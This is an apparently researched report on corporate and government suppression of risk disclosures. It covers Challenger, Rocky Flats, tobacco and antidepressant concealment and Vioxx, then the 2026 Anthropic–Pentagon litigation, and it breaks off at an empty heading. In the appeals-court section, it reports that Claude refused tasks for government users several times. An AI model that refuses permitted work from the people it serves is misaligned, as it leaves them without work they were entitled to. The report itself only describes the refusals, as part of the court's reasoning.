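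A purchasing rule that took effect in December 2008 requires contractors to report to the agency's inspector general, in writing, any credible evidence of certain federal crimes connected with a contract, such as fraud or bribery, or of a False Claims Act violation. If a company's managers knowingly fail to do so, the government can bar it from new contracts. Here the threat of exclusion gives companies a reason to disclose, but the rule does not cover a dangerous product that involves no fraud or corruption.

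All of these laws direct information to the state. Under the 2008 rule, agencies must keep a company's report confidential, as far as the law allows, if the company marks it confidential. Telling the state may not be enough. Thiokol's engineers told the responsible NASA officials about the danger in detail, but the officials did not pass the warning on to the people who could have stopped the launch.

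### A warning at a nuclear weapons plant

Rockwell International ran Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made parts for nuclear weapons, under a contract with the Department of Energy. Much of Rockwell's pay was a fee that the department set every six months, based partly on environmental and safety performance.

In 1982 a Rockwell engineer, James Stone, reviewed a plan to mix toxic sludge with cement and store it in blocks called pondcrete. He told management in writing that the plan wouldn't work, because the blocks would crumble and release the waste. Rockwell went ahead, and in March 1986 it laid Stone off. According to Stone and the government, Rockwell knew by that October that many blocks had not hardened. The Department of Energy found out in May 1988, when some of them leaked.

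By then Stone had gone to the FBI, whose agents raided the plant in 1989. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences in 1992 and paid $18.5 million in fines. Stone also sued under the False Claims Act, and the government eventually joined him. In 1999 a jury found that Rockwell had made false claims for its fees, and the court set the award at about $4.2 million.

The government kept its award, but Stone got none of it. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that he was not an "original source" of the information behind the verdict, as Mondaq explains in *Supreme Court Tightens Rules Regarding Whistleblowers Who Qualify as Original Sources*. He had predicted that faulty piping would ruin the mixture, but the blocks failed after he had left, because Rockwell used too little cement. Engineers who give early warnings must often be right about a danger but wrong about its cause, as Stone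 was, and the law rewarded only knowledge of the fraud itself.

Rockwell had a financial reason to stay silent, since reporting the soft blocks would have put its fee at risk. But this was not a chilling effect either, because the company was hiding its own violations from a customer entitled to know about them, and the penalty it faced was for those violations.

### Where the silence came from

In the clearest case here of a customer silencing a contractor, Thiokol's managers withdrew their warning on the eve of the Challenger launch after NASA objected. The task force's troubles in 1985 came from within Thiokol, whose departments were slow to help. NASA sent an engineer to Utah that October, apparently to speed up the work. The employer was also responsible at Rocky Flats, where it overrode Stone in 1982. A researcher who knew only that a government contractor had ignored its engineers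 could easily blame the government in all three cases.

Secrecy rules can silence people even when neither the employer nor the customer threatens them. In the 1990s, former workers at a classified Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over toxic fumes from waste that they said had been burned in open pits. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would harm national security. The workers could not use evidence they needed, and in 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case.

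Shared interest is the hardest cause to detect because nobody has to apply pressure. From 1981 to 1985, Marshall and Thiokol both wanted the shuttle to keep flying, and they kept raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. An AI developer and an agency that relies on its model could come to tolerate the model's errors in the same way. Protecting employees from reprisals would make little difference if they too had come to see the errors as normal.

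These cases don't show how often contractors suppress warnings. We know about them because a shuttle broke apart, waste leaked or somebody sued. If the morning of January 28 had been warm, Boisjoly's memos would probably never have become public. The record leaves out contractors who kept quiet and were never found out. It also leaves out most of the warnings that were heeded, since a launch that NASA postpones on a contractor's advice seldom leads to an inquiry. Larger collections of whistleblower cases from several industries have the same gap, because they too include only cases in which someone spoke up.

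## Concealed findings in the tobacco and drug industries

Philip Morris blocked publication of an important nicotine study in 1983, about 25 years before Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes. Drug companies, which the FDA has regulated for much longer, gave the agency their disappointing trial results but published mainly the encouraging ones. These companies wanted to protect sales and avoid losing lawsuits, and there is little sign that officials wanted them to keep quiet. AI developers have similar motives, so they would probably leave some findings about dangerous capabilities unpublished even if the government had no power over them.

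### The nicotine study that Philip Morris withdrew

In 1980 Philip Morris hired a psychologist, Victor DeNoble, to help find a substitute for nicotine that would act on the brain in the same way without harming the heart. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* describes an experiment he ran with a colleague, Paul Mele, in which rats kept pressing a lever to receive nicotine through a vein. The rats stopped when the researchers gave them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but not when the drug blocked its effects only in the rest of the body, so the reward had to come from the brain.

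An animal's willingness to work for a drug suggests, but doesn't prove, that the drug is addictive. DeNoble called nicotine a "weak reinforcer" because rats worked less hard for it than for cocaine. Even so, Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* reports that experts thought the paper would have been the first and best of its kind. The surgeon general did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988.

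Philip Morris approved the paper in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it and planned to print it that September. In July, DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw it. He thought one of them had called the work sensitive and the timing wrong. Lawyers had arrived at the laboratory early that year and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents because the industry expected lawsuits. An outside law firm, Shook, Hardy and Bacon, also analysed the two scientists' studies for the company, according to SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*. In April 1984, Philip Morris closed the laboratory and told DeNoble that the laboratory's work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

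The scientists had signed confidentiality agreements that never expired. In 1985 the company refused to let them publish, but in 1986 they began presenting their results at conferences. A company lawyer sent them two warning letters, the second threatening "action". By then they had submitted two papers without permission. One had already gone to press, but they withdrew the other, the nicotine-lever study, for a second time. It was still unpublished when DeNoble testified in the government's racketeering case about twenty years later.

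He was recalling old conversations for one side in a lawsuit, but the company's letters support his account of what happened in 1986. The journal's editor also told reporters in 1994 that Philip Morris had forced the first withdrawal.

The only study that managers encouraged DeNoble to publish found that rats behaved normally after they stopped receiving nicotine, which helped the company argue that nicotine was not addictive. The economic models predict the same selective publication when a company fears the government, so a series of reassuring AI safety reports would not show whether a developer feared officials or lawsuits.

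### Jeffrey Wigand and CBS

Another cigarette maker, Brown & Williamson, fired its head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, in March 1993. He had agreed to keep company information confidential. That autumn the company suspended his benefits and sued him, alleging that he had broken the agreement by discussing his severance terms. He signed a stricter agreement, which bound him for life, to get his benefits back.

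In August 1995 Wigand nevertheless gave an interview to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said that company executives knew nicotine was addictive and that Brown & Williamson had kept a harmful additive in its pipe tobacco. CBS's lawyers warned that the company could sue the network for "tortious interference", which here meant persuading Wigand to break his contract. A broadcaster can defeat a libel suit by proving that its story is true, but truth could make this suit more expensive, because a damaging secret is worth more to the company that loses it. In November, CBS broadcast the programme without the interview.

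CBS also had commercial reasons for caution. Westinghouse was buying the network for $5.4 billion, and a large lawsuit could have disrupted the sale. The family of CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, controlled the company that owned Lorillard, another cigarette maker. ABC had just apologised to Philip Morris to settle a $10 billion libel suit over a report on nicotine. Brown & Williamson had not sued CBS, but CBS had seen what happened to ABC. A private company can evidently create the same chilling effect as the officials in the worked example, where one company goes silent after they punish another.

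State governments helped make the story public. Mississippi was suing the tobacco companies, and its lawyers took sworn testimony from Wigand that November. The *Wall Street Journal* published the testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview nine days later. Congress had similarly helped DeNoble to speak. When FDA investigators approached him in 1994, he told them a secrecy agreement bound him. Philip Morris released him from it under pressure from a House subcommittee, and he testified before the subcommittee in April.

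### What the racketeering judgment found

The Justice Department sued the major cigarette makers in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in August 2006, after a nine-month trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). According to its opinion, Kessler found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive. She also found that they had suppressed research to keep the truth from the public and to limit their liability in court. The government failed to prove that they had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

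Evidence from the trial helps to explain why competition had not led the companies to disclose the facts. In Grossman's model, unravelling starts when the seller with the best product reveals its quality. In 1953 the heads of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public fears about smoking, and the industry agreed that no manufacturer would claim its cigarettes were less risky than the others', which removed that first step. Decades later one company, Liggett, admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and helped the government's lawyers. Kessler found that Liggett had left the conspiracy.

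Kessler also found that the companies suppressed research partly "to avoid regulation which they viewed as harmful", a finding reproduced in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009). William Farone, a former Philip Morris research executive, testified in another case that the company ran secret studies in Germany and meant to keep the results from both plaintiffs and the US government, as California Healthline's *Philip Morris ‘Secretly’ Conducted Studies on Effects of Cigarette Smoking, Witness Testifies* reports. When a Philip Morris lawyer visited DeNoble's laboratory in 1983, he asked whether a government agency would use the same test to demonstrate addiction. DeNoble said it would, and the lawyer complained that DeNoble had "made us into a pharmaceutical company".

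This was fear of regulation rather than retaliation. Officials retaliate when they punish a company for what it said, and regulate when they restrict a product because it is dangerous. But a company deciding whether to publish may see little difference, because it expects to lose sales either way. The export letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 followed a report that people could get around a model's safeguards. Another developer could hide a similar flaw because it expected officials to restrict a dangerous model, even if it was sure they would never punish a company for speaking.

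We know so much about the tobacco companies' motives because courts made them hand over their files, although some evidence disappeared. In 2004 the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven senior executives had broken an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The 2006 judgment required the companies to keep documents from smoking lawsuits public for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. But Judge Kessler refused the government's request to make the companies publish all the health and safety information in their files.

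### Antidepressant trials that the regulator saw

A drug company has far less freedom to hide a trial from its regulator. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, it must give the FDA a plan that specifies what it will measure. When it applies for approval, it must submit the results, including the bad ones. The FDA can therefore tell whether a trial failed on its planned measure, even if the company later reports a more favorable one in a journal article.

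For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues used the FDA's files as a list of what companies had found. They searched the medical journals for each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. In 2022, Turner and other colleagues did the same for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants.

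| What happened to the trial | Older drugs, FDA judged trial positive | Older drugs, FDA judged it negative or questionable | Newer drugs, positive | Newer drugs, not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in line with the FDA's judgement | 37 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Published as if positive | 0 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 |

A doctor who read every article on the older drugs would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94 percent) appeared successful. The FDA had counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51 percent). The published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full evidence did, although every drug still did better than a placebo.

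Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. But journals' lack of interest in failed trials doesn't easily explain why 11 of them were published as successes, since someone had to choose a different analysis from the one originally planned.

Some of the FDA's reviews were on its website, and researchers had obtained others under freedom-of-information law, so these results were not secret in the way a classified assessment is. But few doctors would have looked for them, and nothing in the journals showed that results were missing. For years, the FDA had the full evidence while doctors prescribed the drugs based on a selection of it.

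### Did compulsory registration help?

The rules changed between the two studies. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 law then required companies and universities to register most drug trials on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results of many of them there.

Journals accurately reported only 3 of the 36 unsuccessful trials of older drugs but 7 of the 15 for newer ones. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefits fell by about half. Registration probably contributed, since a company cannot easily hide a trial that is on a public list. But lawsuits over hidden antidepressant trials also put pressure on companies in those years, and there was no comparison group of newer drugs exempt from the new rules.

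*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found an even sharper change among large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers who have publicly registered their main measure can't quietly replace it if it shows no benefit. But registration may not explain the whole drop, because better standard care could also have made new treatments look less effective.

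A legal duty to report does little if nobody enforces it. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to post results. Only 41 percent had posted them within the one-year deadline, and 64 percent had posted them at all. The government had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities did, perhaps because they had more to lose from displeasing the FDA. The registry still let researchers count the missing results.

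### Vioxx and pressure inside the regulator

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The next year it published an article on a trial of about 8,000 patients, in which those taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The article included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among the Vioxx patients. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* said that at least two of the authors knew about the other three well before publication. The authors replied that those three had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.

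Merck had given the FDA the full count before the article appeared, and the agency posted it in February 2001. The drug's label did not describe the heart findings until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims, without admitting fault.

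Merck's motive was commercial, but the FDA had its own reasons to resist evidence that Vioxx was dangerous. David Graham, a scientist in the agency's drug-safety office, had studied the records of 1.4 million patients and found that high doses of Vioxx more than tripled the risk of serious heart problems compared with a rival drug. In November 2004, Graham told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions before a conference that August. He said they implied that he could not present the study otherwise, and that a senior official argued for changing the conclusions because the FDA was not planning to warn about high doses. FDA managers denied suppressing the study and described the dispute as ordinary scientific review. Graham kept his job, and *The Lancet* published the study in 2005.

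Whichever account is right, Graham identified a conflict of interest. The office that had approved Vioxx also had a large say in whether to restrict it, and its officials would have been admitting their own mistake if they restricted the drug. An agency that had bought a dangerous AI model would face the same conflict.

### What studies of whistleblowers leave out

DeNoble, Wigand and Graham are famous, and their experiences may not be typical of people who warn about danger. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had helped the government recover money from drug companies. Twenty-two were insiders, and 18 of these had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. All 26 had sued under the False Claims Act, but only six had set out to use it. They gave motives such as integrity,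 justice and concern for public safety, and none said the Act's financial reward had motivated them.

The whistleblowers had good reason to play down the money, since the median reward was about $3 million. But most felt the reward had not been worth what they went through. Thirteen reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. Beri and Baker (2026) suggest in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that such stress affects whistleblowers' decisions and may help explain why few of them seek anonymity.

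Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases began between 1978 and 2020 and came from 15 industries. Employers retaliated in 17 cases and possibly in three more (57 to 67 percent). At least 26 of the whistleblowers (87 percent) seemed to have moral motives, and at least ten also bore a grudge. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it.

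Because these lists contain only known cases, the retaliation figure could be far too high. Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger and their employers punish 200 of them, or 20 percent. Punishment leads to lawsuits and news stories, so one in ten of those 200 becomes well known, compared with one in fifty of the other 800. A list of well-known whistleblowers would then contain 20 who were punished and 16 who were not. The retaliation rate calculated from that list would be 56 percent, nearly three times the true rate.

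The lists also omit anyone who was too frightened to speak. If those people were right to be afraid, a typical employee who knows about a danger faces a higher risk than those who report one. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but it was too patchy to publish. Most people who spoke up had moral reasons, but the figure on motives also leaves out their silent colleagues, who may have had moral reasons too and decided that the risk was too great.

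Neither study separates employers who retaliated for their own reasons from those trying to please a government customer, as Thiokol's president appeared to be doing after the Challenger disaster. In 43 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, the employer was part of a government, and intelligence was the most common field. So the 57 to 67 percent range cannot be used to estimate how often private companies punish their staff.

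### Which lessons apply to AI developers

The tobacco cases make it harder to attribute a missing AI safety report to fear of the government, because fear of a lawsuit could also explain it. Internal drafts might show which fear was responsible, but lawyers can make them hard for researchers to obtain. Kessler found that the tobacco companies had improperly claimed legal privilege over thousands of documents to keep them from plaintiffs and regulators. An AI developer could likewise keep its most worrying tests from researchers by sending them through its legal department.

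The FDA's power over drug companies gave it nearly complete evidence on antidepressants, but a separate duty to disclose publicly was needed before much of that evidence reached doctors in a usable form. AI developers that share test results with a government agency may likewise tell the public only about the favorable ones. Turner could at least obtain the FDA's reviews, but freedom-of-information law exempts properly classified material, so a researcher could not get the National Security Agency's assessments of AI models the same way.

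A public register of AI safety tests could help, but it would be harder to design than one for drug trials. A large drug trial takes years and is difficult to run in secret, whereas a developer can test a model thousands of times in an afternoon, change the instructions slightly and keep the result it likes best. The register would probably have to cover a limited set of tests and pass marks that the developer commits to before it trains or releases a model. Someone would also need to check for missing results.

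Outsiders can sometimes discover an AI model's dangers more easily than a drug's. Anyone with access to a released model can start testing it immediately, whereas few people could have paid for a trial of 8,000 patients. But cigarettes and Vioxx harmed enough people for researchers to see the damage in medical records, while a model's ability to help build a weapon may leave no trace until someone uses that ability. Outsiders also cannot test a model that the developer does not share.

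AI developers can sometimes cite security as a reason not to disclose a risk, which Philip Morris could not do with DeNoble's paper. But a developer can often publish the result without the method, so security doesn't justify hiding that the danger exists.

AI developers may have a commercial reason to publish alarming findings, because evidence that a model can break into computer networks also shows that it is very capable. Cigarette makers could not use addiction as a selling point in this way. Developers may therefore be more open about dangerous abilities than tobacco companies were about addiction, while still hiding failures that make a product look unreliable. Those failures include the mistakes in military use that would most embarrass the Pentagon, so commercial caution and fear of the government would both tend to discourage developers from publishing them.

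## The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute: what two courts found

In 2026 two federal courts disagreed about whether officials had punished an AI developer for its speech. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled on August 27 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term.

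The dispute was about limits on how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude, and the company's public defence of those limits, not about the publication of a dangerous-capability finding. The rulings are therefore direct evidence of what can happen to a developer that publicly argues with a government customer, but only indirect evidence of what can happen to one that publishes an alarming test result.

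### From the "all lawful uses" demand to the designation

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Lin set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and strike a target by itself. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

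In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new use of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how serious a mistake could be, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He said he based these views on knowledge of how the models behaved, including their "failure modes", and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic shared these concerns privately with the government, which was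 the closest the dispute came to risk disclosure.

The dispute became public in January 2026, when newspapers reported on the talks and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. He repeated the call in a *New York Times* interview on February 12.

On February 24, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said his many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the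 limits.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He also ordered businesses dealing with the military not to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

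Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify the designation afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 under two different statutes. On March 4, the day Anthropic received one of the formal letters, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in California over its designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the orders of February 27. It had to challenge its designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, because Congress gave that court sole power to review such actions.

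### What a government customer may do about a critic

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for lawful speech, but it allows the government to restrict its employees' speech more than other citizens' speech. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whom an Illinois school board had dismissed for criticising its handling of school funding in a letter to a newspaper. The Court told judges to balance an employee's interest in speaking on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently.

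*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this balance to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him from losing the contract over his criticism, but the county could still win if it had good enough reasons or would have ended the contract anyway.

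A developer that already sells to the Pentagon is in much the same position as Umbehr. Protection is less certain for one that is only bidding, because the Supreme Court left bidders out of its ruling. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since applied the same balancing test to a refusal to award contracts.

Officials may also try to punish a critic by pressuring others to cut ties with it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if true, this violated the First Amendment. Hegseth's order resembles that case because it required military contractors to stop dealing with a company he had just denounced.

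The Supreme Court has also limited the conditions that the government can attach to money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government can decide what it pays for, but it can't use the payment to control what recipients say outside the programme. An "all lawful uses" clause would probably pass this test, because it governs what the Pentagon does with a product it has bought. A clause that stopped a developer from lobbying for regulation, or from publishing research on its commercial models, would be much harder to defend. Lin did not need this doctrine, because she was deciding whether officials had punished Anthropic, not whether they could ask for the clause.

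### Why the California court found retaliation

In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff who alleges retaliation must prove three things:

1. It engaged in activity that the Constitution protects.
2. The government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in that response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

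Government lawyers argued that the case involved only a negotiation over terms, not speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had also explained its position to the public, and the limits of military AI are a matter of public concern. She cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on a group's business relationships as unrelated to its speech.

Lin relied heavily on Michael's memo as evidence of the government's motive. The memo listed four reasons why Anthropic had become a greater risk. The company had insisted on terms stricter than the law. It had asked for an approval role in operations. It had used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Its leadership had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

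Lin found little support for two of these. The "approval role" was Anthropic's suggestion that the Pentagon could call it to request an exception to the two limits. The questioning was an unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

Lin concluded that Anthropic's criticism in the press was the main reason. The memo alone doesn't establish that, since two of Michael's other reasons concerned contract terms. But Anthropic only had to show that its speech was a substantial factor, and officials rarely state in writing that a critic's comments to the press are a reason for a penalty.

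The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause privately. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, and in that time had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement.

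The penalties also went far beyond what a dissatisfied customer would need. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked. But Trump's order reached agencies with no military role, such as the one that regulates housing finance, and government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. Lin held that the *Pickering* balance did not apply because officials were using powers that an ordinary customer doesn't have. She added that Anthropic would win even if it did apply.

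Officials had also acted as though they did not believe their own warning. Three days before announcing that Anthropic was a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. Michael sent his "very close" email the day after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model with advanced cyber capabilities.

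Lin also asked government counsel whether officials would violate the First Amendment if they ended a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Counsel was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. That exchange may matter as much as the ruling to a company trying to predict how officials will treat its speech, because the government declined to rule out such plain retaliation.

She also ruled for Anthropic on other grounds, finding that the designation did not fit the statute, that officials had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that their stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) took the ruling as a lesson for officials who make flimsy security allegations and attack companies on social media.

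### What the evidence of chill amounts to

Under the "ordinary firmness" test, courts consider whether the penalty would deter a reasonable person from speaking, even if it failed to deter the plaintiff, so Lin did not have to decide whether anyone had stopped speaking. In *Mendocino Environmental Center v. Mendocino County* (1999), the Ninth Circuit explained that officials should not escape liability because they happened to pick an unusually determined critic. Courts therefore don't measure how much less people published, which is what researchers want to know. The government did not contest this part of the test, so Lin had no opposing evidence to weigh.

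Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court in a brief that the government's actions chilled "professional debate" about the benefits and risks of frontier AI. They were well placed to know, but Lin's judgment contains no example of any of them withholding a report or softening a warning.

Trade associations for government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They said their members feared that officials could do the same to them without findings or process. That fear would affect speech if members thought speaking had provoked the penalty, but much of the associations' complaint was about the burden of removing Claude from members' products. The headings of TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, also emphasise compliance costs and ambiguity.

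The evidence that customers were afraid is more concrete. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is separate from the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic is the plaintiff, but the government offered no evidence against its estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, the designation could have cost Anthropic more than ten times the value of the $200 million contract.

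This shows that officials could make a developer's private customers nervous, which gives other developers more to lose by offending officials. It does not show that customers said less about AI risk.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation during the lawsuit. The company had to prove that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not later repair, so the court considered whether the designation had actually silenced it. The judges refused the request on April 8. According to the order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the case, so the harm was financial.

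They even saw signs that refusing had helped Anthropic. Amodei had told staff that the public saw the company as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. Such publicity gives a developer a commercial reason to defy the government, but a company might not get the same benefit from publishing a flaw in its own product.

The April remark is consistent with Lin's finding because the two courts answered different questions. A penalty can be severe enough to silence most companies even if the penalized company keeps talking. Government lawyers later pointed out to Lin that Anthropic "continues to speak freely". She replied that her March 26 preliminary injunction had restored the earlier situation. That was only partly true, since the injunction did not cover the § 4713 designation, and Anthropic kept speaking while the Pentagon excluded it.

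Anthropic is a poor company in which to look for a chilling effect because it had already made its position public and had little left to protect by going quiet. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of it to other AI companies and defence contractors, so their silence would be better evidence. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit "in their personal capacities", but neither company appears on the list of briefs in its own name. The companies may have been afraid to oppose the Pentagon, or they may have seen no reason to help a competitor keep a customer.

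### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

Section 3252 limits supply-chain risk to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", but § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that Congress still meant "any person" to refer to people with hostile intentions.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected that argument. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, their opinion relied on a dictionary definition of "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On this reading, a supplier can manipulate its product openly and with good intentions. The judges focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA criticises the decision and warns that it creates uncertainty for any company selling commercial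 technology to the military.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas gave three factual reasons for upholding the designation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation overseas, which left officials unsure that Claude would perform as they needed.

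On the speech claim, the majority agreed with Lin about almost everything except causation. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on the safe use of AI, and that exclusion was plainly a serious penalty, but he saw no connection between the two. In the passage reproduced by Reason, he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down.

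Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but read it as a complaint about the missing clause. Hegseth had called Anthropic's conduct a lesson in "how not to do business" with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for unrestricted access. Katsas concluded that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered a security risk.

| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
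|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic's public advocacy protected? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the penalty serious enough? | Yes (the government did not dispute it) | Yes |
| Did the speech cause the penalty? | Yes | No, the refusal of a contract term did |
| Did Anthropic fit the statute's definition of a risk? | No, under § 3252 | Yes, under § 4713 |
| Did officials give it a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, promptly afterwards |

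Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages CCIA quotes, she argued that Congress wrote § 4713 to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), states that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition, but her own words suggest she thought it did not.

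At the hearing in May, Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Courthouse News reported. She also said she saw no evidence of malice despite Michael's memo, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation, she did not need to decide whether it was also retaliation. So only three judges have ruled on the merits of the speech claim, one for Anthropic and two against.

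### Was it the refusal or the criticism?

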